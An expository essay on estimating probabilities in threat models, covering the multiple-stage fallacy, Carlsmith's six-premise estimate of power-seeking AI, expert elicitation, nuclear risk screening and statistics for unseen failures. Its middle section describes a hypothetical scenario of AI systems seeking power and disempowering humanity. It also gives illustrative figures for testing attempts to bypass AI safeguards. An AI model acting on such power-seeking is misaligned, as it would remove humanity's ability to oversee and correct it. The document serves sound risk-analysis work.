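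Treating routes that share a step as independent overstates the chance of success. Suppose an attacker must first bribe an employee, with a 0.5 chance of success, before trying either of two independent routes with chances of 0.5 and 0.4. The chance that at least one route works after the bribe is 0.7, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. An analyst who calculates two complete paths, with chances of 0.25 and 0.20, and combines them as if they were independent gets 0.40, because this counts the single bribe as two separate attempts. Murray and colleagues avoid the error by calculating any shared step separately.

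If a step can be completed by any of several routes, an estimate based on only one of them usually understates the plan's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues discuss this problem for two stages of a biological attack, acquiring the agent and delivering it.

Suppose that each of two stages has three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The chance of passing one stage is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and the chance of passing both is about 0.073. An analyst who considered only one route per stage would get 0.01, about a seventh of the correct figure. But Anterola and colleagues accept that experts disagree about whether enough substitutable routes exist, and think the answer probably depends on the attacker, since a state might have all three routes open to it and a beginner only one.

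### Repeated attempts

The same formula applies to a plan that someone tries more than once. The five-step plan with a hundred unlisted conditions had a 0.12 chance of success. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

The estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds can seriously understate the danger when there are repeated attempts. Anterola and colleagues, for example, allow for twelve attempts a year at compromising systems on a national scale, each with a 0.10 chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 72%. Because they chose these inputs to fit a global total for cyber harm, this result is an illustration rather than a forecast.

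Attempts are often not independent, because the same obstacle can stop all of them. Suppose the 0.12 comes from two parts. There is a 0.3 chance that a piece of malware works against software that every target uses, and if it does, each attempt has a 0.4 chance of success. Ten attempts then give

0.3 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.30

In the extreme case where a single shared obstacle decides everything, ten attempts have the same 0.12 chance as one.

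The average number of successes in ten attempts is 1.2 in all of these cases, so multiplying attempts, probability and harm gives the same expected damage whether or not the attempts share an obstacle. This is adequate for email fraud, where the losses add up. For a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, the difference between a 0.72 and a 0.12 chance of at least one success matters a great deal.

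Attackers may also learn from failure, and defenders may learn from the attempts they notice. A better chance of success may attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this effect, so an AI system that made an attack easier might increase the number of attempts by more than the models suggest.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage, which implied a total of at most about 2%:

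0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied that Trump had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets implied 75%. Trump went on to win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster lists the stages an outcome requires, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. Yudkowsky objects that this can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that happen. One surprising nomination doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate in August 2015. The case against the method rests on three claims about how people use it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes and answers them.

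The first claim is that people don't condition strongly enough on the success of earlier steps. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the weak candidate of August 2015 in the later stages, instead of one who had already won four times. Even a forecaster who knows the chain rule may find conditioning hard, because imagining a surprise changes people's beliefs much less than seeing it happen.

Yudkowsky's second claim is that people overlook alternatives, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can occur without it. Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Leaving that stage out would have raised the estimate to only about 3%, and Yudkowsky agrees that overlooked alternatives were not critical in Silver's case.

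The third claim is that people tend to avoid probabilities close to zero or one, so every extra stage lowers the overall estimate. A sceptic who wants a low estimate will also be tempted to list more stages.

The five-step plan shows how large this last effect can be. With a 0.8 chance at each step, the total is 0.33. If the analyst divides every step into two equally difficult halves, the plan is no harder than before, so each half should have a chance of √0.8, or about 0.89. But an analyst who thinks 0.8 is a reasonable figure for any step, however small, gets

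0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Dividing the plan into twenty parts and assigning each a 0.8 chance of success would reduce the overall estimate to about 0.01, even though the correct value for each of these smaller parts would be 0.95. Someone who has read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to assign 0.95 twenty times.

Kaufman's reply partly defends one of his own posts, which Yudkowsky had used as an egregious example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman had conditioned each probability on everything earlier in his list going right. For instance, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He also thought the cost of simulating a revived person was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society that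 had reached that point would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

Kaufman replied that he saw only one main path to revival. He gave the most obvious alternative, reviving the frozen body itself, less than a 0.1% chance because the protective chemicals are so toxic. He also denied having been a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability needed to be for him to sign up.

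He conceded more on the other points, agreeing that it is hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb what they would mean, and that such predictions should be taken less seriously as a result. He also later corrected his first version, which had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's main argument for the method is that businesses use it successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. They estimate what proportion of people will pass each step, from viewing a product to paying for it, and multiply the proportions. He reports that this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. Going through the steps also counters the tendency to plan too optimistically.

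The website example supports using the method more for attacks with many recorded cases than for new ones. A shop can count how many people reach the payment page and how many of them pay, then calculate the conditional probability from those records. A security company with records of thousands of ransomware cases may be able to do the same. Nobody has such records for an attack that has never happened, so the analyst has to imagine that each earlier step has succeeded, which both Yudkowsky and Kaufman consider difficult.

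Other defenders of the method argue only that counting the stages in an argument is not an objection to it, because the chain rule is true. They say a critic needs to show that a particular stage is unnecessary or that a particular conditional probability is too low.

An argument from many alternatives can err in the opposite direction, by overestimating the chance of an outcome. Suppose someone lists twelve independent ways an AI system could cause a disaster and gives each a 10% chance, because anything lower feels dismissive. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the chance is about 22%. Adding routes raises the total just as adding stages lowers it, and in both cases the error comes from numbers that look moderate one at a time. People making this argument often just observe that there are many ways for something to happen, without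 calculating anything, which makes the overestimate harder to find.

### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

The argument that AI systems might take power from humanity is an important test of these objections, because no record of past cases exists and the estimate has to come from judgement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divides one version of the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each is conditional on the ones before it:

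1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having power over people would allow them to do.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
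4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and multiplied them to get about 5% in April 2021. In May 2022, he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had called the original figure highly unstable, and multiplying six probabilities helps explain why. If the six were equal, each would have to be about 0.61 to give 5%, and raising each to 0.68 would double the product to about 10%. Few people could defend choosing 0.68 over 0.61 for a question such as whether AI developers will have strong incentives in 2060.

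Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's estimate is too low can use Yudkowsky's first objection. Suppose a reader thinks four uncertain premises each have a 0.3 chance, but gives a 20% chance to a rival view on which each has a 0.9 chance. Averaging the two views gives 0.42 for each premise and about 0.03 for all four. The correct calculation keeps the two views separate:

0.8 × 0.3⁴ + 0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.14

If the first three premises turned out to be true, the reader would have good reason to trust the rival view and should put the probability of the fourth at about 0.82. Similarly, anyone updating an old estimate after a premise comes true should reconsider the other premises as well as setting that one to 1, because whatever made it come true may also affect their probabilities.

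Earlier premises can also make later ones less likely. Damage of $1 trillion would be a public warning, and governments might respond by shutting systems down, which would make the fifth premise less likely. Carlsmith discusses warnings and correction at length, and a reader who expects a strong response could reasonably reach a lower estimate than his.

Yudkowsky's second objection, about alternatives, applies to the third premise in particular. Developers could deploy dangerous systems through carelessness even if safe ones were only slightly harder to build. People might also lose control through the combined behaviour of many AI systems, none of which seeks power for itself. Carlsmith's product excludes these scenarios. He says he is addressing one specific worry among many, so the 5% covers only scenarios in which all six premises hold and is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

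The argument could also be divided into premises other than Carlsmith's six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims but notes that the two sets are not identical. Its claims include a separate precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Its claim about power-seeking has no $1 trillion threshold, so it should be easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's fourth premise. Two people could agree completely about the future and still give different probabilities for premises with similar names, so they should compare their totals before arguing about the individual steps.

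Carlsmith cautions readers about assigning subjective probabilities to imprecise claims in a multi-step argument, and he adds an appendix meant to guard against some of the difficulties. Because he states his conditions explicitly, a critic can accept the first four premises, reject the fifth, and calculate how much that changes the result. This is much harder to do with a general statement that the risk is low.

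### How the layout of a model affects judgement

Analysts often show people a diagram or list before asking them to estimate probabilities, and psychologists have tested whether its layout affects the answers. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used tree diagrams that sorted the possible causes of a car failing to start into four to eight branches. They varied which branches they left out, how much detail they gave, and whether they presented a cause as one branch or two.

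*Fault Trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out of the tree. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person looking at the full tree attributes 20% of failures to the ignition, 15% to the starter and 5% to "all other problems". If the researchers remove the ignition and the starter, those causes now belong under "all other problems", which a consistent judge would raise to 40%. An insensitive judge raises it by much less and attributes too many failures to the remaining branches.

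This weakens a common protection against omitted conditions. An analyst may give experts a list of obstacles with a line for anything else, and assume that line will cover whatever the list lacks. The experiments suggest that the experts will assign it too little probability. A low figure for "other" may mean only that nobody thought of the other causes while looking at the diagram.

Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. So in a threat model, listing several examples under "the malware fails" may have little effect on the estimate, but asking for separate estimates of five ways malware can fail could produce a much higher total.

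The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed support theory, a general account of this effect. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so different descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If someone "unpacks" a general description by naming the cases it covers, the judged probability tends to rise, and it tends to rise further if people judge each case separately and someone adds the results. A person asked about "a technical failure" may think of two or three examples. With a list, they consider more examples and estimate a probability for each.

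Unpacking can therefore push an estimate in either direction. An analyst who lists the obstacles in detail but describes the routes to success in general terms will tend to make a plan look too difficult, and one who does the reverse will tend to make it look too easy. Readers of a threat model can check whether it describes obstacles and routes in similar detail. If it lists thirty obstacles but has a single line for "alternative methods", its low probability may be partly due to that difference in detail.

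A consistency check can also catch some of these errors. In Kaufman's example, someone puts the chance of war at 50%, then gives 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the chance of at least one must be higher than 50%. An analyst can apply the same check to a plan by asking people for an overall estimate before showing them the steps. If the overall estimate is 0.3 and the steps multiply to 0.05, one of them needs correcting, and discussing the discrepancy may improve both.

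### Asking experts

When records are scarce, most of the probabilities in a threat model come from experts. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The experts first study the model and the background information, make their own estimates and write down their reasons. They then meet to discuss the results, concentrating on the largest disagreements. After the meeting, each expert makes a second estimate in private, with no obligation to agree with the group, and the researchers combine these second estimates.

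For each value, an expert gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest plausible figure and a best guess, then states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in that range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, since an expert who has to consider both extremes is less likely to settle on one number immediately.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues describe a test problem and ask the experts to suppose it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely the attackers would be to complete a given step with that system's help. The experts repeat this for about five test problems of increasing difficulty. Their estimates link test scores to probabilities, so the researchers can update the model when a better AI system appears. Experienced forecasters also take part and question the experts'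 reasoning during the discussion.

The estimated chance that a multi-step plan succeeds depends on how researchers combine the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 0.9 chance and another gives each a 0.5 chance. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 0.59 and 0.03, which average 0.31. Murray and colleagues run thousands of simulated calculations and take all the values in each one from a single expert, which preserves the differences between experts and keeps the combined model from describing a mixture of views that no expert holds.

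IDEA doesn't ensure that experts condition correctly. Murray and colleagues intend each probability to apply after the earlier steps have succeeded, but their instructions for language models acting as experts ask for the average success rate across attempts by attackers of varying skill. If an expert takes this to include attackers who never reached the step, the result will be too low for the same reason as in the example of the skilled and unskilled gangs. A clearer question would be "Of the gangs that have already obtained administrator rights, how many would manage to copy the data?"

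Small differences in the estimates for each step also compound over a whole plan. Murray and colleagues checked the consistency of their simulated experts by comparing estimates based on two similar cybersecurity tests, and found that paired estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. That difference is small for a single step, but if the estimate for each of five steps rose from 0.80 to 0.836, the plan's estimated chance of success would rise by about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.41. The researchers also accept that agreement between methods can't rule out a shared error, so the simulated experts could be consistent but wrong.

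The researchers' check on a human reviewer gives some evidence that experts notice bad numbers. He was a cybersecurity expert reviewing the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, three of which the researchers had falsified, along with the reasons given for them. His comments on the three were as follows:

| Step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
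| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Obtaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Gathering the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

In each case, his view was closer to the original estimate than to the false one. He objected most clearly to the largest change, which had turned an easy step into a difficult one. He responded mildly to the other two, even though the false value for running malicious code would have raised the plan's overall chance of success by 70% if nothing else had changed.

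The researchers had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he was probably more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be. They don't report what he said about the nine genuine estimates, and a reviewer who objected to all twelve would also have caught the three false ones. If he objected to only those three, the result is impressive, because someone choosing three at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of finding them all. If he objected to six, someone choosing six at random would have about a 1 in 11 chance. A more informative test would use several reviewers, give them no warning, and count both the genuine estimates they reject and the false ones they accept.

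## Putting a limit on the conditions left out

Even careful expert estimates of a plan's steps cover only the conditions the experts had in mind. An analyst can sometimes show that the conditions left out couldn't change the answer much, but the method depends on whether anyone knows what they are. A model of the hospital attack might omit a power cut because nobody had time to study it, and some other event because nobody thought of it. The analyst could look up how often the hospital loses power, but could reason only indirectly about the other event.

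Nuclear engineers make the same distinction. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to a reactor accident and adds up their frequencies. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor operators to deal with whatever such an assessment lacks. An operator may knowingly leave out earthquakes, or accidents during a shutdown, because it has no suitable model or expects them to add little to the total. Other mechanisms are missing because nobody has recognised them. Ageing equipment and poor organisation fall between the two, because engineers know about them but have not agreed on how to model them.

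### Screening known conditions

An operator that knows its assessment leaves something out can add it to the model or change its proposal so that the gap no longer matters. For example, if the model doesn't cover fires, the operator can limit a proposed change to equipment that doesn't help protect the plant from fire. The third option is screening, which means using a stated rule to show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision.

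An analyst can screen out some hazards without numbers, such as avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. Drouin and colleagues also let an operator drop a hazard that can't occur close enough to do damage, or that another part of the assessment already includes. But they don't let an operator drop an accident just because the staff might recover from it in time or because the plant meets its design standards, since the calculated risk might still be too high to ignore. Similarly, "the security team would probably notice" is not enough reason to leave a route out of a threat model. The analyst should estimate how often the team would notice.

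Drouin and colleagues give examples of acceptable limits for numerical screening. Most refer to core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel) and to initiating events (events that start an accident).

| Item left out | Limits |
|---|---|
| Initiating event with strong remaining protection | Below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and below 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events; core damage would also require two separate sets of safety equipment to fail independently |
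| Initiating event with less protection | Below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year and below 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events; the event must not damage the core directly or get past the containment |
| Any initiating event | Below 10⁻⁸ per year |
| Fire in one compartment | Core damage below 10⁻⁷ per year and large early releases of radioactivity below 10⁻⁸; all omitted compartments together below 5% of the core damage frequency from internal fires |
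| Accident sequence | Below 1% of the core damage frequency for that hazard; all omitted sequences together below 5% |

A frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year means one event in a million years of operation. The limits are looser where more protection remains after the event. A threat modeller could likewise set a looser limit for routes that still leave the attacker two independent defences to defeat, and a stricter one for routes that lead straight to the harm.

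The reason for leaving out a condition can also stop being true. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an operator that ignores tornado debris because the plant has barriers against it. That reasoning fails while a barrier is out of place. An AI developer that leaves out a route because its model can't browse the internet would have to reconsider when it gives the model a browser.

### Bounding analysis

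A bounding analysis calculates the most that an omitted item could contribute. Drouin and colleagues require pessimistic assumptions about both how often the event happens and how bad the result is. To bound the effect of fires in a room, for instance, an analyst could use the highest credible frequency of fires, assume every fire destroys all the equipment there, and ignore the sprinklers. An outcome is credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis.

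If the result is still too large to dismiss, the analyst can replace some of the worst-case assumptions with milder ones. Assuming that operators always make a mistake gives a bounding value for human error, while assuming that they make it twice as often as expected gives a conservative value, which is probably too high but isn't an upper limit. To bound the risk, the analysis also has to cover the whole range of cases. Drouin and colleagues describe a study of broken cooling pipes that considers only breaks from 8 to 24 inches wide. However pessimistic it is about those, it doesn't bound the risk, because a smaller or larger break could be worse.

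The network takeover model of Anterola and colleagues shows how this could work for a threat model. An analyst who sets the chance of entry to 1, to allow for any omitted routes, raises the criminals' chance of success from 0.084 to 0.14. Some of those routes, such as buying an administrator's password, would also give the criminals the administrator rights they need later. If the analyst sets that step to 1 as well, the chance of success rises to about 0.20.

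This calculation covers every omitted way of completing those two steps, including ways nobody has thought of. It still relies on the model's estimates for the other steps, which might be wrong for a criminal who got in by an unusual route. It also excludes plans that use none of the listed steps, such as paying an employee to photograph the records.

Bounding is less useful for omitted obstacles. Assuming that there are none avoids understating the danger, but it doesn't show how far a model overstates it. That requires the opposite limit, and the most extreme assumption, that some obstacle always stops the attack, reduces the chance of success to zero. To get a useful answer, the analyst has to set an upper limit on the probability that each obstacle stops the attack, then add up those limits.

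Pessimistic estimates also make risks hard to compare. Drouin and colleagues warn that such estimates exaggerate some contributors to risk and can hide more important ones. Once the analyst has set the criminals' chance of entry to 1, the model can't show whether better email filters would help, because the filters can't lower that number.

### Why small items need a limit on their total

Suppose an analyst leaves out 200 obstacles and can show that each has at most a 0.001 chance of stopping a plan. The chance that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of their separate chances:

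200 × 0.001 = 0.2

This limit holds whether or not the obstacles are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.18. If they always occur together, it is 0.001. It is highest, at 0.2, when no two of them can occur together.

Suppose the plan would have a 0.33 chance of success without the 200 omitted obstacles, and each of them stops at most 0.001 of the attempts that get past all the listed ones. Together, the omitted obstacles can't reduce the chance of success below about 0.26, which is close enough to 0.33 for many decisions. If the 200 omitted items are instead routes to success, with the same limit on each, and the model's estimate is only 0.01, they could raise the chance to 0.21, which is 21 times the original estimate.

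A screening limit therefore has to be small compared with the result it could change. NUREG-1855 allows the omitted accident sequences to contribute no more than 5% of the total. For the plan with a 0.01 chance of success, a 5% limit would allow all 200 routes together to add 0.0005, or one in 400,000 each. If the omitted sequences together exceed 5%, NUREG-1855 requires a stricter limit on each one, which stops an analyst from dividing a large risk into pieces small enough to discard. A similar limit could apply to the steps that Murray and colleagues skip because those steps already succeed more than 85% of the time.

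NUREG-1855 recommends a related precaution for human error. If an accident requires four people to make mistakes, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, multiplying the chances gives one in 100 million. But the errors may have a common cause that the analyst missed. For example, four hospital employees might all trust the same fraudulent email because they had the same poor training. Drouin and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum combined probability of one in 100,000 for all the human errors in a sequence, unless a detailed study justifies a lower figure.

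### Limits too low to check

The stricter the screening limit, the harder it is to find evidence that an item falls below it. Nuclear engineers have met this problem because newer reactors have much lower calculated risks than older ones. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear*, explain that older plants could usually ignore an external hazard that caused core damage less than once in a million years. Under US guidance, operators should adjust this limit to a plant's own risk, which can lower it to once in 100 million years for new designs.

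One of their examples is a solar flare larger than any on record. Sunspot observations go back about 400 years and include no spots big enough to produce one. The researchers use a standard Bayesian estimate that adds half an event to the number observed:

0.5 / 400 = 0.00125 per year

They multiply this by the chance that such a flare would lead to core damage, at most about one in a million, and get roughly one event in 800 million years. Four centuries of observations support only the flare frequency. The chance of core damage comes from a model of the plant, so the result depends heavily on whether that model is complete. The researchers also find that including more moderate flares can push the total above the limit.

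An engineer would need about 300 million years without an event to show from observation alone, with 95% confidence, that it happens less often than once in 100 million years. Even the older limit of once in a million years would require three million years without one.

The combined frequency of the conditions left out also matters, as meteorites show. Fiely and colleagues divide them into 17 size classes and estimate how often each would devastate a plant. Sixteen of the classes each fall below the limit of 10⁻⁸ per year, but their combined frequency is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. An engineer who screened each class separately would leave out all sixteen, even though their total is about three and a half times the limit.

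Fiely and colleagues think that analysing such rare hazards in detail takes a lot of work and does little for public safety. One of their proposals is to compare each hazard with the plant's risk from all causes, which would raise the limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Another is to ignore events that would devastate a continent or the whole world, since a reactor accident would hardly add to the harm. All five researchers work for Westinghouse, which sells these reactors and would benefit from easier screening. Their figures suggest that the higher limit still wouldn't screen out meteorites, because the total for all 17 classes is about three times as high.

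Threat modellers reach this point much sooner. To show by testing that one of the 200 omitted routes has less than a one in 400,000 chance of success, they would need about 1.2 million attempts without a success. In practice, they would have to argue that the route is unlikely to succeed, and the argument might be wrong.

### A category for everything else

Screening and most bounding analyses begin with an item that someone has named. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed a way to include conditions that nobody has named. They define risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. A critic of a well-known reactor safety study had objected that no such list could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick add a category for every scenario not listed elsewhere, which makes the list complete by definition.

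They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but argue that it replaces a vague worry with a question that evidence can help answer, namely how likely the extra category is. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that none of the scenarios in the category has happened yet, because any that had would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this should count.

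Suppose an analyst starts by treating every chance of an unlisted event, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. After n trials without such an event, the estimated chance of one in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This is about 8% after ten trials and 0.1% after a thousand. So the analyst has little reason to give a low estimate for an AI system released last month, even if nothing unexpected has happened so far.

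Kaplan and Garrick also point out that an incomplete list is not in itself a reason to reject a reactor, because a risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. But the amount of missing risk can differ between the alternatives. For example, a developer choosing between an AI model that has been in use for two years and a new one knows more about how the old one fails.

Everett and Dezfuli put a number on the extra category by comparing two estimates. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018), they start with the chance of failure from known causes, K, which comes from a detailed model. They compare it with the total chance of failure, T, which experts judge from experience with similar systems. If known and unknown causes operate independently, the chance of failure from unknown causes is

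U = (T − K) / (1 − K)

If the modeled chance of failure is 10% and experience suggests 30%, U is about 22%. The "leak" of about 0.67 in the ministry example comes from the same calculation applied to routes, with K = 0.7 and T = 0.9.

Everett and Dezfuli cite a NASA comparison showing that analysts early in the Space Shuttle programme had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. They note that risk models often leave out complex interactions between parts of a system, of the kind that contributed to the loss of Challenger and Columbia.

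Rockets at least have a long record from which to judge the total. Everett and Dezfuli observe that launch vehicles have rarely done better than one failure in 200 launches, so an analyst should doubt a claim that a new one will fail less than once in 500. A new kind of AI-enabled attack has no comparable record. If the expert guesses the total, the formula's result is also a guess. Even a good record goes out of date if attackers change their methods or a new model gives them new abilities. The record may also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

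People also tend to give an "other" category too little probability, as Fischhoff and colleagues found with their tree diagrams. An analyst could reduce this effect by estimating the overall probability first and calculating the "other" category's probability from it. But this wouldn't show how severe an unlisted harm would be. An analyst might be able to defend a 5% chance of such a harm without knowing whether it would cost $10,000 or $10 billion.

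### Trials without a failure

Analysts who can run trials have a more direct method. If a condition occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a condition never appears in a set of trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its probability, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For ten trials, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. If the true probability were higher than 26%, ten trials in a row without the condition would happen less than 5% of the time. For 60 trials, the limit is about 5%, and for 300, about 1%.

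The method works for both kinds of error. If an AI agent completes an attack on a practice network ten times out of ten, the chance that some obstacle would stop it there is at most 26%, and calculating this limit doesn't require a list of the obstacles. If ten attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the chance that the next attempt of the same kind will succeed is also at most 26%. Many cyber tests have too few runs to give a much lower limit.

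All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the next case comes from the same population. Ten runs on one practice network count as ten trials of conditions that vary between runs, such as a tool crashing, but only one trial of conditions that vary between networks. If 40% of real companies had a security setting that would stop the agent, but the practice network didn't, a thousand successful runs on that network wouldn't reveal the problem. After success on only one network, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of networks with such a condition is 95%.

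Testing gives less assurance when attackers can retry and adapt. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to bypass an AI model's safeguards and all of them fail, which limits the chance of success to about 1% per attempt. At 1%, attackers who made a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To limit the chance of any success in those thousand attempts to 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. Even that would not be enough if attackers learned from each failure, because their later attempts would be better than the ones in the test. If someone published a method that worked, the next attacker's chance of success might be close to 100%.

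Trials of an older model don't count towards the limit for a new one unless the analyst can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. A developer that released a new version every month and tested each one ten times would have 120 trials after a year, and might claim a limit of 2.5%. But that figure assumes that all twelve versions behave the same way. The limit for the newest version, based on its own ten trials, would be 26%.

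### Failure types seen only once

Trials that do produce failures can help estimate how many kinds of failure have not yet been seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will produce a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials.

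Suppose an AI agent makes 60 attempts at an attack on a practice network. For each attempt, the testers record either a success or the reason the agent stopped, such as an expired password or a crashed tool. If nine of the reasons appear exactly once, the estimate is

9 / 60 = 0.15

Nine of the 60 runs failed for a reason that appears in no other run. Each of these failures would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 59 runs, so new types of failure seem to turn up about 15% of the time.

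The Good–Turing estimate of 15% is consistent with the rule of three, which gives a limit of about 5% for something that never happened in 60 trials. The 5% limit applies to one condition chosen in advance, such as a power cut, while the Good–Turing estimate covers all the unseen types together. Ten unseen types at 1.5% each would make up the 15%. It would be a mistake to apply the 5% limit to "anything we haven't seen yet", because the 60 runs contained many failures that were new when they first appeared.

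An estimate from 60 runs is also imprecise. If another six types had appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be about 7.6 percentage points, so any value from almost zero to 30% would be reasonably consistent with the results. If no type had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but that wouldn't prove the list was complete.

The estimate also depends on how the testers sort the failures. If they record the exact error message, most failures will look unique and the estimate will be high. If they use only "technical problem" and "human problem", they may never record a new type, even when a run fails in an unexpected way. They should choose the categories before the runs begin, and make them narrow enough that failures of the same type would need the same response.

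Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones. An attacker who repairs each problem breaks this assumption. Suppose a crashed tool stops a third of the runs at the second step. Once the attacker fixes the tool, more runs will reach the later steps, where they may meet obstacles that few earlier runs reached. A more capable AI model can have the same effect, so the chance of a new failure type may rise as the agent improves. On a network with active defenders, the agent may fail in ways that could not have occurred in the test, so the 15% would be a poor estimate of its chance of meeting a new failure type there.

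The estimate also doesn't measure how serious a new type of failure would be. One might delay the attack by a minute, and another might expose the attacker to the police. Testers can make the estimate more informative by counting only failures that ended the attempt, although this leaves them with less data.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where trials are impossible, the estimate depends on an argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, the researchers point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made an arithmetic mistake. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

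P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues that its new model can't help amateurs sabotage a power station, and calculates a one in a million chance of such an attack this year. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of an attack would be one in a thousand. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

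This is eleven times the developer's figure, and about 90% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its calculation and reduced its figure to one in ten million, the total would fall only from about 11 to 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce the total to about 6 in a million, so the developer would do better to pay for an independent review of its reasoning.

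*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because the model might be wrong, and that possibility accounts for most of the doubt about the result.

The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. For example, a plan might have an estimated 0.33 chance of success, with a 10% chance that the argument behind that estimate is flawed. If the chance of success given a flawed argument is between 0.2 and 0.5, the corrected figure is between 0.32 and 0.35. A reader can usually ignore that difference, but should not ignore a flaw term ten times as large as the estimate.

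The formula needs two numbers that are hard to estimate. A reviewer can base the chance of a flaw on how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong, but few people have kept such records for AI. The chance of the event if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and a reviewer who has no idea can only say that it is at most 1. Using 1 in the power station example would raise the upper limit to about 1%, ten thousand times the developer's figure.

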